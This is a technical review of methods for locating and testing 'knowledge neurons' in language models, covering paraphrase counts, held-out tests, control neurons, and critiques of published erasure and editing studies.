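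There are two similar checks for knowledge neurons:

- **Unrelated prompts.** Take nine prompts about nine different relations and run the whole procedure as if they were paraphrases of one fact. Any neuron with a high share is probably general-purpose.
- **Shuffled answers.** Keep the nine prompts about Ireland but score the neurons for "Lisbon". Neurons that rank highly for both "Lisbon" and "Dublin" probably respond to the wording or help to name cities in general.

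Scores should be based on log-probability when the answers are shuffled. With scores based on probability, almost any neuron for "Dublin" would appear to score higher than those for "Lisbon", simply because "Lisbon" is so unlikely after a prompt about Ireland.

Repeating either check a few hundred times, with different prompts or answers, gives each neuron a null distribution to compare with its real score. If tens of thousands of neurons are tested separately, many will pass by chance. A stricter test adjusts every score, null or real, by subtracting the neuron's average null score and dividing by the standard deviation of its null scores. It then takes the highest adjusted score in each null run and keeps only neurons whose adjusted real score exceeds 95% of those maxima. Without the adjustment, a few general-purpose neurons would raise the threshold too high for any neuron for the fact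 to pass.

### How many paraphrases to use

The number of paraphrases needed depends on how much a neuron's scores vary across them. To get a standard error of 10% of the mean, a researcher needs 25 paraphrases if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 100 if it equals the mean. Halving the standard error takes four times as many paraphrases. About ten may be enough to find a neuron that scores far above the rest, but separating neurons with similar averages can easily take 30 or more. With only three or four, it's better to report the score for each prompt than a confidence interval.

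These numbers assume independent wordings. If m paraphrases share each syntactic form and their scores have a correlation of ρ, then n paraphrases are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Thirty paraphrases in three groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth only 5.5. A new sentence structure therefore adds more than another synonym.

Computing time is the other limit. Chen and colleagues report that finding knowledge neurons once took about 20 seconds for GPT-2 and five minutes for Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B. They don't specify whether "once" means one prompt or all the prompts for a fact. Their total of about 26 days on 24 processors suggests the latter, because at five minutes per prompt the Llama experiments alone would have taken over 200 days. On that reading, thirty paraphrases of one fact would take about 17 minutes on Llama, or two and a half hours if the five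 minutes covers only one prompt.

A pilot study can show how many paraphrases the main run needs. Chen and colleagues tested their code on one fact from each of their 36 relations. A pilot of that size, with 30 paraphrases per fact, would take at most 90 hours on one processor. The researcher can then recompute the selection shares with 5, 10, 15 and 20 of the paraphrases and use the smallest number at which the leading neurons' shares stop changing much.

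## Testing the selected neurons on new paraphrases

Researchers usually test a set of knowledge neurons by suppressing or amplifying them and measuring how much the answer's probability changes. The main studies mostly use the same prompts for this test as for finding the neurons. This makes the test partly circular, because integrated gradients already estimates the effect of removing a neuron on those prompts.

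### Why the search prompts make a weak test

When the attribution method varies one neuron's activation at a time, silencing that neuron on the same prompt only repeats the measurement. When the method varies a whole layer together, silencing one neuron adds some new information, but a high score still makes a fall in the answer's probability likely. Doubling the neuron's activation is a less circular test because it goes beyond the range over which the method adds up gradients.

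*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this kind of error circular analysis, or "double dipping." Researchers who make it use the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. With many candidates, the bias can be large. Suppose the scores on a prompt were pure noise, normally distributed around zero. The four highest-scoring of BERT-base's 36,864 neurons would still average about 3.9 standard deviations above zero on that prompt. On a new prompt, the same four would average zero. Selection inflates real scores in the same way, even though they aren't pure noise.

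Checking one attribution method against another doesn't solve the problem. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that if a researcher treats one method's neurons as the right answer, a second method's score measures only how much the two methods agree.

### A sounder test

A better test uses wordings that played no part in the search:

1. Before scoring any neurons, set aside whole templates, including at least one with a different sentence structure. No choice in the search can depend on them, including the threshold and the number of neurons to keep.
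2. Find the neurons with the remaining prompts and fix the set.
3. Suppress and amplify these neurons on the held-out prompts. Record the change in the correct answer's log-probability, its probability and the model's top answer.
4. Repeat the test with control neurons and control prompts.

With nine templates, a researcher can use six to find neurons and three to test them, then rotate until every template has been used for testing. Each rotation may select different neurons, so this tests the selection procedure rather than one particular set of neurons. The test prompts can also go beyond ordinary paraphrases. Yona and colleagues tested the neurons they found for people and places on aliases, acronyms, misspellings and other languages.

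The controls deal with different alternative explanations. Here they are for the two neurons that Dai and colleagues found for Ireland's capital, in layers 9 and 10:

| Control | Example | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons from the same layers | One random neuron from layer 9 and one from layer 10 | Removing any neurons there lowers the answer's probability |
| Neurons from another fact of the same relation | France's neurons, on prompts about Ireland | Any neurons for capitals would do |
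| Prompts for another fact of the same relation | Ireland's neurons, on prompts about France | The neurons help to name any capital |
| Unrelated prompts | Ireland's neurons, on a prompt about someone's native language | Removing the neurons damages the model in general |
| Swapped values | Ireland's neurons, set to their values on a prompt about France | The neurons supply a constant signal unrelated to Ireland |

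The random set should have as many neurons in each layer as the selected set, as in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025). In that study of grammar, disabling 5,228 selected neurons changed the grammatical category of the next word in 41.2% of cases. Disabling the same number of random neurons in each layer changed it in 3.6%. Matching the size of the activations also helps, because silencing a neuron that is already close to zero changes almost nothing. One random set may be unusual, so it's best to draw several hundred and count how many have at least as large an effect as the selected set.

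A researcher can combine the second and third controls into one number. Let E(a, b) be the fall in log-probability on held-out prompts for country b after suppressing the neurons for country a. Then

specific effect = ½ [E(Ireland, Ireland) + E(France, France) − E(Ireland, France) − E(France, Ireland)]

Suppose suppressing Ireland's neurons lowers the log-probability by 0.50 for Ireland and 0.30 for France, while suppressing France's neurons lowers it by 0.40 for France and 0.20 for Ireland. The specific effect is (0.50 + 0.40 − 0.30 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.20. Any drop that suppressing Ireland's neurons causes equally on every prompt cancels out, as does any extra drop that occurs because Ireland's answer is easier to disrupt. The calculation has to keep the sign of each change because Balogh found that zeroing high-scoring neurons can raise the answer's probability.

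An experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* shows that testing selected neurons on new wordings and comparing them with random neurons isn't enough to establish that they store a particular fact. Qwen3 0.6B answered ten questions about capitals by choosing between two options. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the logit gap between the options by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effects carried over to rephrased questions, and the same procedure cut the gap by 24% on ten new questions. But replacing the neurons' values with their values from questions about other capitals barely changed the gap.

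The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, so they couldn't have distinguished one capital from another. Zeroing them removed a constant signal that the model needs in order to answer. The sample was small and the task was multiple choice, but a search for knowledge neurons that relies on zeroing could lead to the same mistake, which the swapped-value control would reveal.

### The original tests on BERT

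In 2021, Dai and colleagues reported that suppressing a fact's neurons lowered the correct answer's probability by 29.03% on average, and amplifying them raised it by 31.17%. Suppressing or amplifying neurons chosen by activation alone had almost no effect. Dai and colleagues don't describe holding out any paraphrases, and they didn't include random neurons in this test.

They came closer to testing new wordings when they used text from the web. For each fact, they collected up to ten texts that mentioned both the subject and the object, such as Ireland and Dublin, and masked the object. They also collected texts that mentioned the subject, whether or not they mentioned the object, and masked random words. The neurons selected for each fact had an average activation of 0.485 on the first group and 0.019 on the second. Neurons chosen by activation alone were about equally active on both (2.472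 and 2.312).

This shows that the neurons respond to text outside ParaRel, but not that they respond to one specific fact. The blank in the first group calls for a particular kind of answer, such as a city, while the blank in the second could be any word. A neuron that helps to name any city would produce the same difference. Masking the names of other cities in the second group would have been a better control. The test also measured only activation, so it doesn't show whether suppressing the neurons would affect the answer on these texts.

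Dai and colleagues used random neurons as a comparison when they edited facts. They tried to replace the answers to ten facts per relation, after discarding neurons shared by 10% or more of the relation's facts. Editing the remaining neurons changed the model's answer in 48.5% of cases, compared with 4.7% for random neurons. The answer changed to the intended one in 34.4% of cases and to something else in about 14%.

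"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" also reports an attempt to erase whole relations by zeroing the value vectors of the 20 neurons selected most often across each relation's facts. For place of birth, perplexity rose by 106.6% on the erased relation and 1.1% on other relations. The difference was smaller for citizenship (36.7% compared with 4.2%). This is good evidence that the neurons matter more for the erased relation than for others, but it doesn't concern individual facts.

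### Using one prompt's neurons on another

One test in *Knowledge Localization* uses new wordings, although Chen and colleagues don't present it that way. They found that manipulating neurons from a fact's other paraphrases had less effect on a prompt than manipulating the prompt's own neurons, especially when agreement between the neuron sets was low. As a control, they also manipulated random neurons, equal in number to the prompt's own.

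Part of this gap may come from circularity, since only the prompt's own neurons were selected using the test prompt. The sets also differ in size. A fairer comparison would select two sets of equal size, one from paraphrases with similar wording and one from paraphrases with different wording, and test both on a prompt that wasn't used to select either.

### Erasing facts from Llama 3 8B

The same study tested whether erasing a fact works for all its wordings. Chen and colleagues zeroed the weights attached to three sets of neurons: those from one prompt, the union of those from all the prompts, and those with a high Consistency-Aware Score. As before, a fact is inconsistent if its KN-Consistency Score is below 0.1.

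The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B. The columns for the same prompt and its paraphrases show the share of prompts on which the model no longer gave the correct answer. The next column shows the share of unrelated prompts with unchanged answers.

| Facts | Neurons erased | Same prompt | Paraphrases | Unrelated answers unchanged | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | One prompt | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
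| Consistent | Union | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Consistent | Consistency-Aware Score | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 2% |
| Inconsistent | One prompt | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent | Union | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Inconsistent | Consistency-Aware Score | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

With one prompt's neurons, the fall from 0.34 to 0.04 on inconsistent facts is similar to the falls in GPT-2 (0.50 to 0.09) and Llama 2 7B (0.36 to 0.11). If the neuron sets differed only because the threshold exaggerated small differences in score, erasing one set would also have harmed the answers to the paraphrases. The low agreement between sets therefore seems to reflect a real difference in which neurons matter for each wording.

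Erasing the neurons that supposedly expressed a fact did not reliably suppress the correct answer, even on the prompt used to find them. The model still answered correctly in about two-thirds of cases.

A score of 0.04 also means that the model still answered 96% of the paraphrases correctly. Few models are that accurate on unfiltered cloze prompts, so the test probably covered only prompts that the model answered correctly before the edit. The paper doesn't describe such a filter.

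The union looks effective on the paraphrases of inconsistent facts, but it also changed half of the unrelated answers. The Consistency-Aware Score was much more selective, removing 30% of the paraphrased answers and changing only 12% of the unrelated ones. These rates aren't strictly comparable, because any change counts for an unrelated prompt, while a paraphrase counts only if the model loses the correct answer. The perplexity results are similar, although Chen and colleagues measured perplexity on only five randomly chosen passages at a time.

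The paper doesn't describe holding out any paraphrases for testing. The union and the Consistency-Aware Score select neurons using all of a fact's prompts, including those in the test, while the single-prompt set uses only one. The improvement from 0.04 to 0.30 or 0.40 therefore compares a single-prompt set tested on new wordings with sets tested on the wordings used to select them. The earlier manipulation test suggests that the advantage would shrink on new wordings, since for these facts the neurons from other paraphrases had much less effect than the prompt's own.

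Chen and colleagues found similar results for inconsistent facts when they replaced answers instead of erasing them. On paraphrases, the new answer appeared in 8% of cases with one prompt's neurons, 33% with the union and 29% with the Consistency-Aware Score. Perplexity rose by 8%, 93% and 14% respectively.

They also edited 100 randomly chosen facts one after another in Llama 3 8B and repeated this five times. The table gives means and standard deviations across the runs.

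| Measure | One prompt's neurons | Consistency-Aware Score |
|---|---|---|
| Success on paraphrases | 0.08 ± 0.12 | 0.41 ± 0.23 |
| Unrelated answers unchanged | 0.48 ± 0.14 | 0.39 ± 0.10 |
| Average of the three editing measures | 0.29 ± 0.16 | 0.42 ± 0.18 |
| Rise in perplexity | 37% ± 24 points | 29% ± 18 points |

If the runs are independent, the 95% interval for the difference on paraphrases is about 0.05 to 0.62. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Given this much variation, the differences in the other three rows are too small to show which method is better. With both methods, more than half of the unrelated answers had changed after 100 edits, so neither could safely erase a long list of facts.

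### Erasing facts in seven languages

Cao and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind for MATRICE. They zeroed the weights attached to the selected neurons and compared the results with those for AMIG and for random neurons. "Reliability" covers the edited facts, "generality" their paraphrases, and "locality" unrelated facts. The figures are percentages averaged over seven languages.

| Model | Neurons erased | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
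|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT | MATRICE | 57.05 | 51.44 | 8.46 |
| mGPT | AMIG | 42.04 | 37.23 | 7.66 |
| mGPT | Random | 34.16 | 29.94 | 5.94 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATRICE | 68.23 | 61.52 | 10.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | AMIG | 50.29 | 44.53 | 9.16 |
| Llama 3 8B | Random | 40.85 | 35.81 | 7.10 |

Cao and colleagues define locality as the share of unrelated prompts on which the edited model gives the same answer as before. A locality of 8.46 means about 92% of the unrelated answers changed. They explain that improving reliability and generality in several languages required editing relatively many neurons, and that their low threshold introduced noise and damaged other facts.

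This undermines the claim that MATRICE locates the neurons accurately. Its neurons did better than random ones on every measure, with 23 points more reliability on mGPT and slightly higher locality, so they are more relevant to the edited facts. But removing the same number of random neurons changed 94% of the unrelated answers, so the test removed enough of the model to disrupt almost any answer. To show that the neurons are specific to a fact, researchers would need to remove so few that removing the same number at random has almost no effect.

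The reliability figures are also hard to interpret. The printed formula counts how often the edited model gives a target answer, but an erased fact has no new target. Reliability is probably the share of prompts on which the model loses the correct answer. If so, editing random neurons removed 34% of the answers to the edited facts but changed 94% of the answers to unrelated ones. Editing random neurons should affect both groups about equally, so the two measures can't be on the same scale.

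Cao and colleagues don't describe holding out any paraphrases. Their method also combines prompts in all seven languages before selecting neurons, so testing an edit in Finnish or Korean doesn't test it on a new language.

The same problem affects two of their other experiments. In one, they took prompts that the models answered wrongly in four languages, doubled the activations of the selected neurons and measured the rise in accuracy. For Llama 3 8B on one relation in Finnish, accuracy rose by 45 points with MATRICE and 28 with AMIG. But they had used the correct answers to choose the neurons, so the rise doesn't show that the model already had the facts. Accuracy also couldn't fall, because it started at zero on prompts chosen for their wrong answers.

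In the other experiment, they trained only the weights attached to the selected neurons, using facts that the model had got wrong. Llama 3 8B then answered 98% of the new English prompts correctly with MATRICE's neurons and 64% with random ones. It also kept more of its old answers with MATRICE's neurons (86% against 72%). This suggests that these neurons are useful ones to train, but the search for them had used the whole dataset, including the facts later used for training.

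### Editing away from the located site

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a successful edit confirms that the researcher found where the model stores a fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of the prompt, restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns.

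They then used ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one feed-forward layer, to make the model give a false answer. If p is the false answer's probability before the edit and p* its probability afterwards,

rewrite score = (p* − p) / (1 − p)

so an edit that raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.90 scores about 0.90. If location mattered, edits should have worked best at layers where tracing showed a large effect. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

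ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left to explain. But even with weaker editing methods and on tasks closer to the knowledge-neuron tests, such as erasing or strengthening a known fact, tracing explained at most 3.2% more of the variation. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers *could* store a given fact, and that an edit at one layer can override information from others.

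They studied whole layers with a different localisation method, so the result doesn't transfer directly to knowledge neurons. But they cite Dai and colleagues' suppression and amplification tests as an example of the reasoning they question. Such tests don't show whether intervening elsewhere in the model could change its behaviour in the same way.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a case where comparing selected locations with random ones was misleading. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. Editing 16 selected heads worked far better than editing random ones when they used a simple edit calculated from the heads' activations. But when they trained the best possible edit for each location, random heads often worked just as well. They also edited 24 heads one at a time, and five of these edits were each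 as effective as training the whole model.

The strength of the edit matters for knowledge neurons too. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) introduced FiNE, which selects neurons by their direct contribution to the answer and then trains a change to their weights. In its tests on GPT-J, edits to knowledge neurons found and rewritten with Dai and colleagues' method succeeded 18.1% of the time, compared with 21.5% for the unedited model. Applying FiNE's trained edit to the same neurons raised success to 66.6%, so the low figure was due more to the editing method than to the neurons. FiNE's own neurons reached 99.8% with the same kind of edit, which suggests that the choice of neurons still matters.

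Location may have more influence on what else an edit changes. FiNE and ROME both succeeded in over 99% of cases on GPT-J. But on a locality test in which most prompts kept the subject and changed the relation, FiNE scored 84.2% and ROME 37.4%. Their editing procedures also differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the choice of neurons alone.

Cao and colleagues found that edits can succeed even at randomly chosen neurons. When they replaced English answers in Llama 3 8B, the edit worked 61% of the time at random neurons, 50% at neurons selected by AMIG and 82% at neurons selected by MATRICE. Adding the new answer's vector to many neurons may make the model give that answer to almost any prompt, which would fit with the low locality. Dai and colleagues changed only about four neurons, and their success rate with random ones was zero.

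*Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble* (2024) also found that a fact can be edited without first locating its own neurons. Locating neurons for about 200 facts, a quarter of the dataset, gave almost the same editing success as locating them for every fact, and better locality. The paper takes this as a sign that models store similar facts close together. It could equally mean that a trained edit works in many parts of the model.

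Where an edit is made might still affect how well it lasts. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the components that look up a fact from later ones that extract the answer. It hypothesizes that editing the lookup components is more robust, because someone may find another way to extract a fact that remains in the model. Testing on held-out paraphrases is a mild check of this robustness, since it shows whether the fact returns when a user asks for it differently.

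### What a successful edit proves

A successful edit shows that changing those weights is enough to change the answer on the prompts tested, but not that the model stored the fact there or that no other location would work. A trained edit is especially weak evidence of where the fact was stored, because training adjusts the weights to produce the new answer and can often succeed even at an unrelated location.

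Setting a few neurons to zero is a more informative test because it adds no new answer. If this lowers the correct answer's probability on held-out paraphrases and the controls show little change, the neurons help the model express that fact under several wordings, but the test doesn't establish that they store it. Someone who only wants to erase the fact doesn't need to know where it is stored and can measure whether the answer disappears on new wordings while other answers stay the same.

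To test a claim about where a model stores a fact, researchers need a model in which they already know the fact's location. *LACUNA* provides such a model by fixing which parameters will hold certain knowledge before training the model on the data. Researchers can then run a localisation method and count how many of those parameters it finds.

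## Interpreting disagreement between paraphrases

We don't know in advance where an ordinary model stores a fact, so when the method selects different neurons for two paraphrases, there are several possible explanations. The method may be adding stray neurons to a stable core, or the model may use different neurons for different wordings. The selected neurons may also have little to do with the fact, or the search may cover the wrong part of the model. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model, and even of the same fact.

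### A stable core with stray neurons

The most optimistic explanation is that all the paraphrases share a few neurons for the fact, and each wording adds others of its own. Dai and colleagues make this assumption when they filter out disagreement between paraphrases.

Stray neurons usually do raise the answer's probability on the prompt where they score highly, so they aren't measurement errors in the usual sense. They count as stray only because they raise it for a reason unrelated to the fact.

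There is some evidence that paraphrases of a fact share a core of neurons. In *Capability Localization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 facts, each worded five ways, and located about 15 neurons per prompt in GPT-J. On average, two wordings of a fact shared 37.3% of their neurons, or five to six. (The paper's introduction gives 27.5%, or about four.) Huang and colleagues count this against localisation, because the same fact should give nearly the same neurons. But the overlap is far greater than chance, since two random sets of 15 neurons would almost never share even one.

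The erasure experiments on Llama 3 8B are harder to reconcile with a core. For facts with low set agreement, erasing the neurons found for one prompt rarely removed the answer on its paraphrases. The method may have missed the core on those prompts, but at least some of the neurons it found were relevant, since erasing them sometimes removed the answer on the original prompt.

Trivial edits to a prompt would help to distinguish unstable neuron selection from a real response to wording. A researcher can add a space or a line break at the start of the prompt and score the neurons again. If the set of selected neurons changes as much as it does with a paraphrase, the selection threshold is probably exaggerating tiny differences in score. If the set changes only when the words do, the model is responding to the wording. Averaging over more paraphrases can't settle the question, because the average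 becomes steadier with more prompts even if the prompts share no core set of neurons.

### Neurons that belong to the prompt

In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen and colleagues conclude that many facts have no fixed set of neurons. Under their alternative, query localisation, each wording of the prompt (the query) has its own knowledge neurons, and the attention modules select which ones to activate.

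Their evidence for the link between neurons and wordings comes from the manipulation and erasure experiments. To study selection, they changed the model's attention. An attention score A(r, c) measures how much position r in the text draws on position c. For every attention head, they added up the attention that each position receives:

S(c) = Σᵣ A(r, c)

They called a position in a given head a "knowledge synapse" if its total exceeded α times the average total, for a chosen α. They then weakened or strengthened the attention scores at these positions and measured the effect on the prompt's own knowledge neurons, the neurons from its paraphrases and random neurons.

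Changing the attention had a large effect only on the prompt's own neurons. Weakening it lowered their activations and the answer's probability, for facts with either high or low set agreement. Strengthening it changed the answer's probability much less. Chen and colleagues attribute this to saturation, since attention was already selecting the right neurons.

These results would probably occur even if the weakened attention scores had not been specially selected. Attention supplies much of the input to every feed-forward layer, so disrupting it should change activations there. The activations of the prompt's own neurons can also drop more, because the search chose those neurons for their strong contribution on that prompt. Chen and colleagues don't describe weakening the same number of other attention scores for comparison, which would show whether the knowledge synapses are special.

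The rule for choosing the synapses is doubtful too. In GPT-2 and Llama, each position divides a total attention of 1 between itself and the positions before it, so the average total received is also 1 and the threshold equals α. The first token can attend only to itself, so it receives 1 from itself plus some from every later token. The last token receives attention only from itself, and less than 1. With α = 1, the rule would select the first token in every head and never the last, whatever the prompt. Some heads also give the start of the text a lot of attention by default. Balogh found that the most important head in GPT-2 Small's last layer puts 45% of its attention there.

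A stronger test would run the model on the first wording, silence that wording's neurons, and set the second wording's neurons to the values they take when the model processes the second wording. If both sets can express the fact and attention only determines which set is active, the answer should recover. If it doesn't, the neurons probably work only with their own wording.

### Several groups that can each express the fact

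The model may instead have backup neurons that take over automatically. In their 2023 multilingual study, Chen and colleagues called such neurons "degenerate", a term from biology for different structures that can do the same job. They distinguished degeneracy from redundancy because each neuron may also serve other facts, so deleting it could impair the model's recall of those. Testing every subset of a fact's n neurons would take about 2ⁿ runs, so they searched only for pairs.

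Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, extended the idea to groups of any size. They define the groups by two conditions: activating any one group gives the answer about the same probability as activating all of them, and suppressing every group makes that probability far lower. To find the groups, they cluster a fact's knowledge neurons by how strongly they are connected, then keep the stable clusters that give the answer a high enough probability.

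In GPT-2, suppressing some of a fact's groups lowered the answer's probability by 9% on average, and suppressing all of them lowered it by 56%. In the same comparison, the change for the earlier method's pairs was less than 1%, even when both neurons were suppressed.

How strongly the contrast between 9% and 56% supports backups depends on the starting probability. For facts with two groups, suppressing one lowered the probability by 7.9% and suppressing both lowered it by 53%. If the groups were not backups, and suppressing each one subtracted the same amount from the answer's log-odds, log[p / (1 − p)], the results could still look similar. With a starting probability of 0.99, if suppressing one group lowers the probability by 7.9%, suppressing both lowers it by 48%, close to the published result. With a starting probability of 0.10, suppressing both lowers it by only 15%. The result is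 therefore strong evidence of backups only if the starting probabilities were fairly low. Reporting changes in log-odds would remove the ambiguity.

The study also didn't test paraphrases. Its closest experiment replaced, added or deleted characters in the prompt. Suppressing the degenerate neurons made the model less robust to these errors than suppressing other knowledge neurons or random ones. This suggests that degenerate neurons help the model handle typos, but the result may not extend to paraphrases that change the sentence structure.

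A ready backup is also hard to reconcile with *Knowledge Localization*, which found that suppressing a prompt's own neurons had a marked effect. The effect should have been small if another group of neurons could take over fully. The backup may be only partial, or the search may have found neurons from both groups.

Suppressing the neurons from two wordings separately and then together would distinguish a backup from a shared core and from prompt-specific neurons. Here are invented falls in the answer's log-odds on the first wording:

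| Explanation | Suppress first wording's neurons | Suppress second wording's neurons | Suppress both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets contain a stable core | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Each set belongs to its own wording | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Each set is a backup for the other | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

### Different parameters for different tasks

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) asked in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* whether a model uses the same parameters for a fact when the format of the question changes. Their formats included sentence completion, fill-in-the-blank, open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false questions.

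Elhelo and colleagues first looked at how two OLMo 3 models acquired facts during training. If a model stores each fact in one place, then once it can retrieve a fact in one format and is competent at another, it should be able to retrieve the fact in the second format too. This prediction failed in 47.9% of 1,031 cases for the 7-billion-parameter model and in 50.3% of cases for the 32-billion-parameter model. But they counted a model as competent at a format once it could retrieve a quarter of the facts, so some of the failures may reflect a weak grasp of the format.

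They then searched four other models, two from the OLMo 2 family and two from Gemma 2, for small sets of neurons and attention heads specific to one fact in one format. They trained a mask to meet three conditions:

- **Necessity:** zeroing the selected components removes the answer.
- **Sufficiency:** copying their activations into a prompt with the subject blanked out restores the answer.
- **Specificity:** neither change affects the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format.

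On prompts about countries' official languages, zeroing the components in OLMo 2 7B cut accuracy by 29–89% in the target format and by at most 8% in other formats. Copying the components' activations restored 69–102% of the accuracy lost by blanking out the subject.

A mask trained to affect only one format is likely to find whatever separation exists, so these results don't show that the model stores the fact once per format. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that other parameters may contribute and that they don't know how many sufficient sets each fact has. They suggest excluding the components already found and searching again, which would also test for backups.

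This explanation can't account for most of the disagreement on ParaRel, because ParaRel's prompts all have the same format, a statement with a blank. The study also provides some of the best evidence for a core set of components that keeps working when a prompt is reworded. Elhelo and colleagues trained each mask on five paraphrases and tested it on two others in the same format, and the same components worked for the new wordings. However, they only analyzed facts that the model answered well in every format, and a core may be easier to find for those.

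To test for an effect of format, a researcher can measure agreement between two rewordings of a statement, and then between a statement and a question that use almost the same words. If format matters most, agreement should be much lower between the statement and the question.

The answer format also affects how well erasing a fact works. When Gemma 2 9B named the countries of landmarks, zeroing a format's components cut accuracy by 20–72% for direct answers, but by only 12–30% when the model wrote out its reasoning first. A fact that seems erased may therefore come back if a user asks the model to think step by step.

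### Neurons that steer the output

A neuron can change an answer's probability without carrying information about the fact. It might push the prediction towards names of cities or away from words such as "the".

Balogh argues that knowledge neurons do this in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. His 27 routing neurons there made up, on average, over a third of each prompt's top 20. Some of the 27 respond to ordinary, predictable text, and others push the prediction towards common function words or suppress unlikely candidates.

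When Balogh zeroed the top 20 neurons, the correct answer's probability rose on 17 of his 20 prompts and clearly fell on one. For five pairs of countries, he also copied these neurons' activations from a prompt about one country's capital into a prompt about the other's. The model never switched to the first country's capital, and that capital's probability changed by less than 0.02 percentage points.

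Twenty prompts is a small sample, but 17 rises against one fall is unlikely to be chance. It is less clear whether the result applies to the neurons that Dai and colleagues found in BERT. Their neurons for Ireland's capital are in layers 9 and 10, below the last layer, and Balogh found no comparable routing group in GPT-2's earlier layers. He also took 20 neurons from a single prompt without filtering by paraphrase, whereas Dai and colleagues kept about four per fact. He acknowledges that the overlap expected by chance is too low a benchmark, because any search for influential neurons will tend to find influential routing neurons.

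Dai and colleagues' counts suggest narrower steering. Facts with different relations share almost no neurons, so most of the neurons they identified in BERT aren't general-purpose. But facts with the same relation share about 30% of their neurons. Some of these pairs have the same answer, such as two countries in Africa, and others may share neurons that help with the relation or a type of answer.

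General-purpose routing neurons also do not easily explain why paraphrases disagree, since they should make the sets of neurons located for each paraphrase more similar. Balogh predicts that edits to these neurons will carry over to other phrasings, but in the erasure experiments, edits for inconsistent facts did not. Neurons that respond to particular combinations of words would explain the disagreement better.

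*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* applies Dai and colleagues' search to grammar, using sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" must agree with a noun. In BERT, the search found one neuron for the plural words and another for the singular ones. It selected the plural neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those". Suppressing that neuron lowered the probability of other plural words, such as "several", and of "scattered", which often appears with plural nouns but doesn't require one.

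By several measures, the grammar neurons were about as localised as those for facts, and they were in the same upper layers. Editing them reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between singular and plural. The paper concludes that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", or regularities in how words go together, and that these don't amount to knowledge. The results are a good reason not to treat a successful search as proof that a neuron stores a fact. They don't show that the neurons found for facts contain no factual information, because a model could keep grammar and facts in the same kind of neuron.

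Huang and colleagues also question whether the located neurons are specific to facts. In GPT-J, doubling the located neurons' activations raised the answer's probability for 85.1% of samples, but doubling random neurons' activations also raised it for 72.3%. Zeroing the located neurons lowered the probability for 72.4% of samples, while zeroing random neurons lowered it for 82.6%. These figures count only the direction of each change, so a tiny fall from zeroing random neurons counts as much as a large one. They are therefore compatible with the average fall of 29% that Dai and colleagues reported, but they show that direction alone can't validate a set of neurons.

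Huang and colleagues suggest that models localise broad capabilities instead of individual facts. They averaged over whole datasets to find what they call "commonality neurons". In Llama 2 7B, the neurons found from two halves of a collection of maths problems overlapped by 96%. But averaging hundreds of prompts would make almost any selection of neurons stable, so the 96% can't be compared with the 37% overlap between single prompts. Better evidence comes from Llama 2 13B, where zeroing these neurons lowered average accuracy on three tasks by about 18 points and zeroing random ones had almost no effect. This shows that the neurons matter for the tasks, but we can infer little from it about whether the model also has neurons for individual facts.

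The swapped-value control is the most direct test of steering, because if neurons carry a fact, transferring their values should also transfer its answer. Balogh's five attempts are too few to be conclusive, and a repeat should include neurons from earlier layers.

### A stable neuron for the subject

Yona and colleagues looked for neurons at the subject's name instead of at the blank. In Qwen2.5 7B, the top neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of the 200 people, places and other entities they tested. Suppressing the top neuron for Barack Obama cut recall of facts about him from 1 to 0.12, on a scale anchored to the model's answers about unknown names. Recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996.

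Yona and colleagues also replaced the name in a question with "X" and activated the entity's neuron at that position. They tested 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name. The right answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens for 63.3% of these questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which probably makes the result look better than a fixed strength would.

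Different forms of a name often selected the same neuron. This was true of most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama", of "FBI" and the agency's full name, and of "Paris" in several scripts. If other entities behave like these three, paraphrases may disagree because the usual search is done too late, at the blank instead of at the entity's name. In prompts about Ireland, for example, a stable neuron would respond to the word "Ireland", while the neurons found at the blank would vary with the rest of the sentence.

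This neuron would help the model recall everything it knows about Ireland, so it can't by itself store the fact that the capital is Dublin. The results are also much weaker in other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 40 of the 200 neurons passed the suppression test, and five of those passed the activation test. Alternative names led to exactly the same neuron in 50% of attempts, compared with 30–40% in OLMo, Mistral and OpenLLaMA.

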